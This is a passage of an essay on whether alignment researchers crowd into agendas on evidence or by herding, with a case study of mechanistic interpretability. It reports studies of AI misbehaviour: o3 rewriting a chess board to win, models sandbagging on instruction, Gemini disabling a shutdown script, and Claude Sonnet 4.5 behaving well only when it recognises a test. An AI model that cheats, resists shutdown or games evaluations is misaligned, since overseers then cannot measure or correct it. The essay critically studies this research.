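OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not reach the same approach independently. Geoffrey Irving moved from OpenAI to DeepMind and pressed his new colleagues to build large language models, and Dario Amodei led the scaling of GPT-3 at OpenAI before he ran Anthropic. The companies' agreement could therefore reflect common incentives, the influence of a few people, or both.

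Convergence on RLHF could also reflect good evidence. To show how much RLHF mattered commercially, Ngo cites a test in which people preferred the answers of a small model trained with it to those of a model more than 100 times larger trained without it. But the same result would have impressed anyone who wanted models to do what people ask, whatever their reason. Ngo's account is also partly a memoir by a critic, and he deliberately gives less weight than usual to what people said about their own motives.

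Incentives can also reduce the number of alternatives. In the comments, a member of the research group ACS recalled that in early 2023 the group had discussed several promising ways to make language models more capable. It published none of them and worked instead on the theory of agents made of other agents. The member said the group then had trouble keeping staff and raising money because "you get ~zero credit for steps not taken".

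These explanations often predict the same headcount, but they differ in what should happen if conditions change.

| Explanation for a crowded agenda | If newcomers couldn't see others' choices | If a strong result went against the agenda |
|---|---|---|
| Shared evidence | About as many would join | Most would leave |
| Tractability | About as many would join | They would leave if it made progress less likely |
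| Company incentives | About as many would join | They would stay while companies wanted the work |
| Selection for visible output | About as many would join | They would stay while they could still produce results |
| Information cascade | Fewer would join | Most would leave |
| Reputational herding | Fewer would join | They would wait for others to leave |

### Whether entry follows results or endorsements

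People who join an agenda because of evidence should arrive after important results, while those who are deferring should arrive after endorsements, such as a famous researcher's post or a funder's call for proposals. An observer could date the results and endorsements and count how many people joined after each.

Successes and endorsements often come together, because well-known people endorse agendas that have just had a success, and many newcomers hear of the success from them. Cases where only one occurs are the most informative. If a good result attracts nobody to an agenda for a year, and dozens of people join after a prominent researcher praises the result, the praise probably mattered. But it may have mattered because it brought funding, or because most people learned of the result from it.

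MATS could get a clearer answer by running an experiment. It could give half of its applicants a list of agendas with their theories of change and main results, and give the other half the same list with headcounts and funders added. With about 2,200 applicants, as in summer 2026, a difference of four percentage points between the two halves in applications to an agenda would be unlikely to arise by chance. The experiment would measure how visible popularity affects applications, but not how it affects what people work on years later.

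### Whether independent reasons agree

Supporters of an agenda could each write down, without consulting one another, why they believe in it, where they got each reason, and what would change their minds. Comparing their answers would show how many reasons come from the same source.

This test can mislead, because people may give the same reason when it is the best one, or different reasons when each has invented a justification for a choice made on other grounds. Wentworth expects that someone whose argument for working on an easy problem fails will promptly find another argument for it. As a remedy, Ngo proposes that people state publicly which beliefs a decision depends on, and later either admit that those beliefs were wrong or explain that their reasons have changed.

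Researchers can also say whether they would have chosen differently without knowing what others were doing. Suppose 100 people joined an agenda, 60 of them answer, and 15 say they would have chosen differently. If the other 40 resemble those who answered, a quarter of the entrants were herding. Without that assumption, the share could be anywhere from 15% to 55%, even if everyone who answered was right about their own motives. Manski recommends working out such a range before adding assumptions to narrow it.

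### Overlapping authors in research on scheming

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute questioned the independence of research on scheming, in which an AI system secretly and strategically pursues goals that people did not intend. They observed that most of the papers reporting such behaviour came from "a small set of overlapping authors". These authors belonged to a close community that had argued that AGI could arrive soon, and the critics saw a constant risk of bias and groupthink.

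Overlapping authorship makes the papers weaker evidence than the same number from separate teams, but it doesn't show that anyone was herding. New specialities have few authors, and people who already worry about scheming are the most likely to study it. The critics didn't measure the overlap or compare it with the overlap in other young fields.

Summerfield and colleagues' objections to the experiments are stronger, because they apply regardless of who did the work. In one study, researchers told models to give wrong answers to questions about dangerous subjects, and they did. A model that was only following instructions would do the same. In another, researchers reported that models often cheated at chess against a powerful program. Summerfield and colleagues accepted this for OpenAI's o3, which tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games, but the researchers also defined unexpected moves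 as cheating, and these might just have been bad moves.

A researcher behind several of the criticised papers welcomed the critique and agreed that claims about how often models misbehave need proper controls. The researcher added that some of the work is stress testing, which is meant to find out whether a model ever breaks its rules, and a single failure is enough to show that it does. Summerfield and colleagues did not deny that models might scheme, and they praised the field for sharing its code and data. Their critique covers only work published by mid-2025. The critique is a good reason to want separate teams to repeat the main experiments, but it is poor evidence that researchers reached a false conclusion by copying each other.

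### Whether outsiders reach the same view

One outsider who judges independently can provide more evidence than all eight copiers in the opening example. If her signal is also right 70% of the time, a favourable verdict raises the odds from about 3:1 to 7:1, and an unfavourable one lowers them to 1.3:1.

Outsiders must know enough to judge, however, and they can herd too. The language researchers who dismissed neural networks were experts in a neighbouring field, and many of them made the same mistake. How outsiders are chosen also matters. Wentworth wants to recruit people with the technical knowledge of a physics postdoc because he finds that they tend to see ways to approach the hard problems. If the field recruited them for that reason, their agreement with him would not be an independent check.

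Outsiders' work can help show whether a convergence is justified, even if they never give an opinion on it. According to Transformer, academic language researchers have complained that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability "reinvent" or "rediscover" existing methods. This wastes effort, but agreement between two groups that haven't read each other's work is better evidence of a method's value than agreement between two groups that have read the same papers.

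### Whether blinded ratings hold up

Summerfield and colleagues compare work on scheming with the ape-language research of the 1960s and 1970s, which shows why it helps if assessors don't know the expected answer. The psychologist Herb Terrace was teaching sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim. When he studied recordings of the lessons, he found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim to make the right signs. Decades earlier, a horse called Clever Hans had seemed to do arithmetic by stamping a hoof, until investigators discovered that he was using his trainer's breathing as a cue for when to respond.

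Someone who knows which agenda is popular may find its results more convincing. To test for this, an organiser could remove names, institutions, funders and headcounts from descriptions of each agenda's theory of change and results, then ask experts to rate them. If the popular agendas still got the highest ratings, social proof would be a less likely explanation for their size. If their ratings fell without these details, reputation had probably been inflating them.

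Experts would recognise many agendas from the description alone, so the test would work best on proposals from unknown researchers. Raters trained in the field would also share its assumptions.

Experimenters can apply the same idea to alarming interpretations of a model's behaviour. Some studies tell a model both to complete a task and to let itself be shut down, and treat its wavering as resistance to shutdown. Summerfield and colleagues suggest a harmless equivalent, in which a model must recommend one dessert but learns that another is better. If the model wavers just as much over desserts, its wavering over shutdown is weaker evidence that it wants to survive.

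### Whether people leave when the evidence turns

After Terrace published his negative findings, funders abandoned ape-language research. One would expect this if support for the field had been based on evidence, but a cascade could have collapsed in the same way. And when funders withdraw, researchers have to leave regardless of what they believe.

People can also abandon an approach because of herding. According to one commenter on Wentworth's post, when the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in effect declared defeat, many people concluded that any approach resembling its agent foundations work was doomed. If that is right, they were responding to a judgement by the agenda's best-known proponents rather than to a new result that ruled the approach out.

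Staying is equally ambiguous. Suppose the ten researchers in the opening example learn of an unfavourable test that is right 80% of the time. If they all judged independently, the odds fall from about 4,800 to 1 to about 1,200 to 1, and they should stay. If eight of them copied, the odds fall from 3 to 1 to about 3 to 4, and anyone without further evidence of her own should leave. An observer who sees all ten stay can't tell whether they have strong independent evidence or have mistaken each other's choices for evidence. Only a result strong enough to persuade someone who had assessed the agenda carefully would distinguish the two cases, and alignment research seldom produces one.

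## A test case: mechanistic interpretability

Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse engineer neural networks, is a real case on which to try the tests for herding. The agenda grew quickly, critics suggested that people were following a few leaders, and then some of the evidence counted against it. In March 2025 a leading team announced that it was cutting back its work on a very popular interpretability method, partly because its own experiments had gone badly.

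### What the researchers do

A neural network's inner workings are produced by training rather than written by hand. The 2024 review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* describes the agenda as turning those workings into algorithms and concepts that people can understand. One well-known discovery is the induction head, a part of a language model that continues repeated patterns. After the sequence ABABA, it uses what followed the earlier As to predict B.

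Single neurons are often hard to label because they respond to several unrelated things. Researchers address this with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), the main tool of sparse coding. An SAE converts the list of numbers that represents a model's activity at one point into a much larger set of components, called latents, only a few of which are active at once. It then approximately reconstructs the original numbers from those few. Researchers label a latent by looking at the texts that activate it most. If each latent matched one concept and the reconstruction were perfect, they could list every concept in a model and check the list for signs of deception. Some researchers called this hope enumerative safety.

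### How interest grew

*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) traces the term "mechanistic interpretability" to Chris Olah, who first used it publicly in 2020 while studying image classifiers at OpenAI. He wanted to distinguish his work from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a classifier's decision. Many researchers had begun to distrust these maps. Several people from the project moved to Anthropic and began studying language models.

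| Period | Signs of interest | Results by then |
|---|---|---|
| 2020–21 | A series of posts by OpenAI researchers | Small circuits in image classifiers |
| 2021–22 | Anthropic begins studying language models; Neel Nanda publishes a popular guide | Induction heads |
| 2023 | Researchers start publishing at academic conferences as well as on forums | Anthropic's first major SAE paper; a partial account of one skill in a 70-billion-parameter model, after months of work |
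| 2024 | First workshop at a major machine learning conference | SAEs that work on frontier models and rebuild their activity more accurately |
| 2025 | Over 600 people attend the second workshop | SAEs lose to simpler methods on several practical tasks, but help researchers discover unexpected things inside models |

Saphra and Wiegreffe cite eleven follow-ups to the SAE paper from 2024. At least three had lead authors on Google DeepMind's interpretability team. In a 2024 update, the team said its two main goals were applying SAEs to larger models and studying the basic science of SAEs. So a few groups produced a fair part of the surge.

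The data on trainees are worse. Transformer reported in December 2025 that applications to MATS had grown roughly twentyfold in three years, but that figure covers every research agenda. Even after MATS decided to reduce interpretability's share of its programme, about 27% of its summer 2026 applicants applied to at least one of its main interpretability streams. There seem to be no yearly counts of papers or trainees with a consistent definition.

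### The claim that people followed Anthropic

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Hiscott wrote that attention to the agenda should depend on its track record, not primarily on "the sentiments of Anthropic leadership and associated grantmakers". The wording implies that such sentiments had driven the agenda's growth, but they offered no evidence about who had joined or why. In a later comment on a DeepMind post, a commenter, evidently Hendrycks, also blamed a "genius worship culture" around Olah.

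Hendrycks and Hiscott also suggested that mechanistic interpretability attracts mathematically inclined people who like the idea of a complete, detailed explanation. People who chose the field for that reason would be acting on a shared taste rather than herding.

Their AI Frontiers article lists five disappointing methods, including saliency maps and SAEs. Some saliency maps hardly changed when researchers replaced parts of the network with random values. But counting this against mechanistic interpretability is unfair, because its founder chose the name to distinguish it from work on saliency maps. Hendrycks also promotes a rival approach, representation engineering, which studies patterns of activity across many neurons, so he has a stake in the argument, as Anthropic's leaders do on the other side.

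Saphra and Wiegreffe describe incentives more than deference. They wrote that students need advisers, funders need people to fund, and "There is free pizza." The joke has a factual basis, since charities linked to effective altruism had given millions of dollars in grants for this research, and student societies at elite universities discussed it over meals.

The remark was about why established researchers in natural language processing (NLP) had adopted the word "mechanistic". Many of them already studied the insides of language models, so they may have relabeled their work more than they changed it. The passage therefore suggests that the label attracted money and students, but it is weaker evidence that people abandoned other agendas. Counts based on the label probably also exaggerate the field's growth.

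### The case that the interest was justified

In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a 2023 dialogue between Nanda, Ryan Greenblatt and others, Nanda agreed that the work was not yet useful for anything outside interpretability. He was optimistic because researchers kept finding structure inside models, when they could have found an incomprehensible mess. In his best example, researchers could explain 77% of what one component of a small model contributed, or 30–40% under a more specific account.

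A sceptic in the dialogue thought that explanations needed to be far more complete than this. Even a tiny model does most of what GPT-4 does when predicting ordinary text. By the sceptic's estimate, an explanation covering less than 98% of GPT-4's performance would only describe a model about as good as GPT-3.5. Researchers could therefore explain 90% of a dangerous model and miss everything that made it dangerous. Nanda replied that the important differences probably lay in a few places, where researchers could look for them. The sceptic still thought the agenda was a reasonable bet for some resources.

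In 2023, supporters of mechanistic interpretability had good evidence that networks contain readable structure, but little evidence that reading it would make AI safer. That was enough to justify exploring the agenda, but not letting it dominate a training programme.

A more practical success came in 2025. The rate of misbehaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests fell to zero with Claude Sonnet 4.5, because the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well during them. When Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic found a pattern of activity associated with this awareness and subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8%. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, opens with this example. But Lindsey's team used a simple technique called steering, and SAEs did not beat it.

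Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a reason to study interpretability that doesn't depend on safety. Scientists use AI to predict DNA and protein sequences, and interpretability could help them understand the patterns the AI finds.

### The harmful-prompt experiment

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported the results behind the March 2025 announcement. They tested whether SAEs could help detect prompts with a harmful purpose, a task that people outside interpretability care about. Some prompts included jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to ignore its rules. Others looked harmful but were innocent, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous question.

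The team trained detectors on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, with jailbreaks that hadn't appeared in training. The simplest detector was a linear probe, which multiplies each number in the model's activity by a learned weight and adds up the results. The other detectors could use only SAE latents. The team expected these to work better on unfamiliar prompts, because a detector built from a few clean concepts should be less likely to learn accidental patterns.

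The scores below are the chance that a detector rates a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one.

| Detector | Familiar kinds of prompt | Unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| One SAE latent | Too weak to fit even the training prompts | Below the linear probe |
| About 20 SAE latents | Almost perfect | Distinctly worse than the linear probe |
| Linear probe on the activity as rebuilt by an SAE | About 0.002 lower than the linear probe | 0.04–0.05 lower than the linear probe |

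The last row suggests that SAEs throw away information that matters. With a loss of 0.05, a detector ranks about one in 20 pairs of prompts wrongly, instead of one in 1,000. Retraining the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap between the SAE detectors and the linear probe.

SAEs did help the team find a flaw in its data. One latent separated the two sets of prompts well because it responded to question marks, and only the harmless set contained questions. The team removed such differences before the final comparison, which probably helped the linear probe too.

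Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found similar results across many datasets. They looked for an advantage from sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in difficult conditions, such as scarce or mislabelled data, but simpler methods did about as well. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they recalled that promising results kept disappearing once they found a strong method to compare with, which was discouraging because "we really wanted SAEs to win".

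Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, thought the harmful-prompt experiment was weak evidence about whether SAEs break activity down correctly, because even a perfect SAE might not beat a linear probe at this task. He argued that if simpler methods win, people should often lower their opinion of interpretability as a whole, not just of SAEs. Nanda replied that he had changed his mind for several reasons, including failures on other tasks, known defects in SAEs, and the difficulty of finding convincing uses for them. Smith and colleagues had likewise written that the experiment alone would not have made them change direction.

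### A broader change of direction

Smith and colleagues did not call SAEs useless in their March post, but they suspected that the field had put too much effort into them. One person who had worked on the experiments commented on the post that they now thought less of interpretability in general and had mostly moved to other work, including evaluations. In July, Nanda told Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast that he no longer hoped to reverse engineer models completely, but he thought a partial understanding could still help if combined with other safety methods.

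Around the start of December the team set out a new programme, which Nanda (2025) presented in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. The team would choose proxy tasks close to concrete safety problems and try the simplest method first. For example, when Google's Gemini model sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down, the team read the model's written reasoning before trying anything more elaborate. The model seemed confused about whether finishing its task or allowing the shutdown took priority. Once the instructions gave shutdown priority, the model always complied.

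Richard Ngo criticised the new programme in a comment on the team's post. He worried that much of the field had given up on understanding intelligence deeply, and saw pragmatic interpretability as another step in that direction, though a more principled one. Rohin Shah, who co-authored the March results, replied that most progress in the world comes from modest improvements. Another objection, raised in the discussion of *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, is that work will survive because it scores well on tasks, whether or not anybody understands the model better.

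In *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, Lee and Arcuschin Moreno planned the 2026 workshop partly as a debate between the pragmatic and ambitious approaches.

### Whether people followed results or endorsements

Anthropic's 2023 SAE paper reported a result, but it was also a kind of endorsement because Anthropic published it. Saphra and Wiegreffe observe that Anthropic's work often becomes a focus for the whole community. They also note that NLP researchers had been interested in sparse codes since at least 2018, apparently without causing a similar rush. This suggests that Anthropic's name mattered. But the comparison is loose, because the earlier researchers could not have tried the method on today's large language models.

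Spring 2025 should have been more informative, because the negative results came out in March and Amodei published his essay calling for more interpretability research in April. Newcomers should have become keener on the field if they were following leaders, and more cautious if they were following evidence. But the evidence was mixed, because researchers had also just used cross-layer transcoders, a tool related to SAEs, to show a model planning ahead. There is also no public data on how many people joined the field each month.

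### Whether independent people reached the same view

Supporters wanted SAEs for different reasons. Marks thought that many, perhaps most, hoped for enumerative safety, while he had always treated SAEs as a rough way of grouping a model's activity. He expected approximate explanations to be useful, and thought interpretability would never be useful if they weren't. These differences are slight evidence against the idea that everyone borrowed the same argument.

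Researchers outside the field provide better evidence. Before Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability", NLP researchers were already probing language models, studying single neurons and testing what happened when they altered them. Many mechanistic interpretability researchers reinvented such methods without knowing the older work, and this independent agreement supports the judgement that the inside of a model is worth studying.

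The NLP researchers also knew by 2019 that a badly designed probe could seem to extract more information from random numbers than from a trained model, so they needed proper comparisons. Saphra and Wiegreffe warned in 2024 that many criticisms of earlier probes also applied to SAEs. Kantamneni and colleagues then learned for themselves that strong comparisons were important. If mechanistic interpretability researchers had read the NLP work more closely, they might have tested SAEs against simple methods a year or two earlier. Any such delay came from insularity, and it could have happened even if nobody was copying Anthropic.

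The negative results are not fully independent either. Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan worked on both the harmful-prompt experiment and the study by Kantamneni and colleagues. But Apollo Research, a separate organisation, also found that linear probes beat SAE probes at detecting deceptive behaviour. Kantamneni and colleagues had hoped for the opposite result, so bias towards a fashionable conclusion is an unlikely explanation.

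### Whether the work looked good without its reputation

Nobody seems to have asked experts to rate interpretability proposals with the names and institutions removed. Testing methods against simpler ones removes some of the influence of reputation, because a detector's score doesn't depend on who invented it.

For much of 2024, researchers judged SAEs mainly by how few latents they used and how accurately they reconstructed a model's activations. New designs kept improving these figures, so researchers always had something to publish. The DeepMind team later concluded that, in the six months after Anthropic's paper, it had learned little about whether SAEs could do what it wanted. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* likewise warns that accurate reconstruction may be a poor guide to practical value.

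This fits both Wentworth's account of selection, in which people stay on problems that yield visible results, and the appeal to taste that Hendrycks and Hiscott describe. The DeepMind team noticed a strong bias among interpretability researchers, itself included, towards elaborate and intellectually satisfying techniques.

### Whether doubts were already public

Doubts were public well before the retreat. In 2021, Hendrycks left interpretability out of a list of important safety problems. In the 2023 post *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, Segerie recalled struggling to answer when asked after a presentation what the point of the research was. Two months before DeepMind's announcement, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) listed the agenda's unsolved problems, including several with SAEs. Its contributors came from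 Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Apollo Research, several universities and elsewhere.

Pluralistic ignorance is therefore a poor explanation for the agenda's popularity, at least after 2023. Still, public criticism understated private doubt in one small case. The sceptic in the 2023 dialogue had considered writing a post like Segerie's but dropped the idea when Segerie's appeared, so readers saw one long critique when at least two people could have written one.

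Public doubts were also slow to change what people did. The DeepMind team thanked Shah for being right about many of its new conclusions well before the rest of the team. Argument alone seems to have persuaded few researchers until they had measurements. That is reasonable if the arguments were inconclusive, but it also means that nobody ran the decisive comparisons until many people had already committed themselves.

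### Who left, and why

The DeepMind team's own retreat from SAEs looks like a response to evidence. The team had spent much of 2024 working on them, tested a prediction, found it false, and considered that result alongside failures elsewhere. Anthropic's leaders were still enthusiastic, so the decision can't be explained by deference to them or a wish to stay with the crowd.

It is much harder to tell whether other researchers who changed direction found the evidence convincing, trusted the DeepMind team, or both. The team is prominent, Nanda trains many newcomers, and *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* calls on other researchers to join the new programme.

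However, researchers did not leave en masse. The second workshop drew its 600 people months after the negative results, and Arb Research's 2025 survey still found dozens of people working on sparse coding. One weak public result can break a cascade, but people kept working on this agenda after several negative results from well-known researchers. That counts against a pure cascade, though the record doesn't show why they stayed.

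Headcounts could also miss a large change, because someone who stops improving SAEs and starts using linear probes to monitor models still counts as an interpretability researcher. The commenter, evidently Hendrycks, thanked Nanda for explaining himself in public because "Most people pivot quietly".

Nobody seems to have asked interpretability researchers whether they would have chosen the field without seeing others choose it, so the public record cannot show how many would have. It also cannot show whether newcomers responded more to the March results or the April essay. MATS could investigate this by comparing what applicants wrote about SAEs before and after those two months. It could do the same for pragmatic interpretability after December 2025, and check whether applicants who favoured the new approach mentioned its results or only the team that had adopted it.
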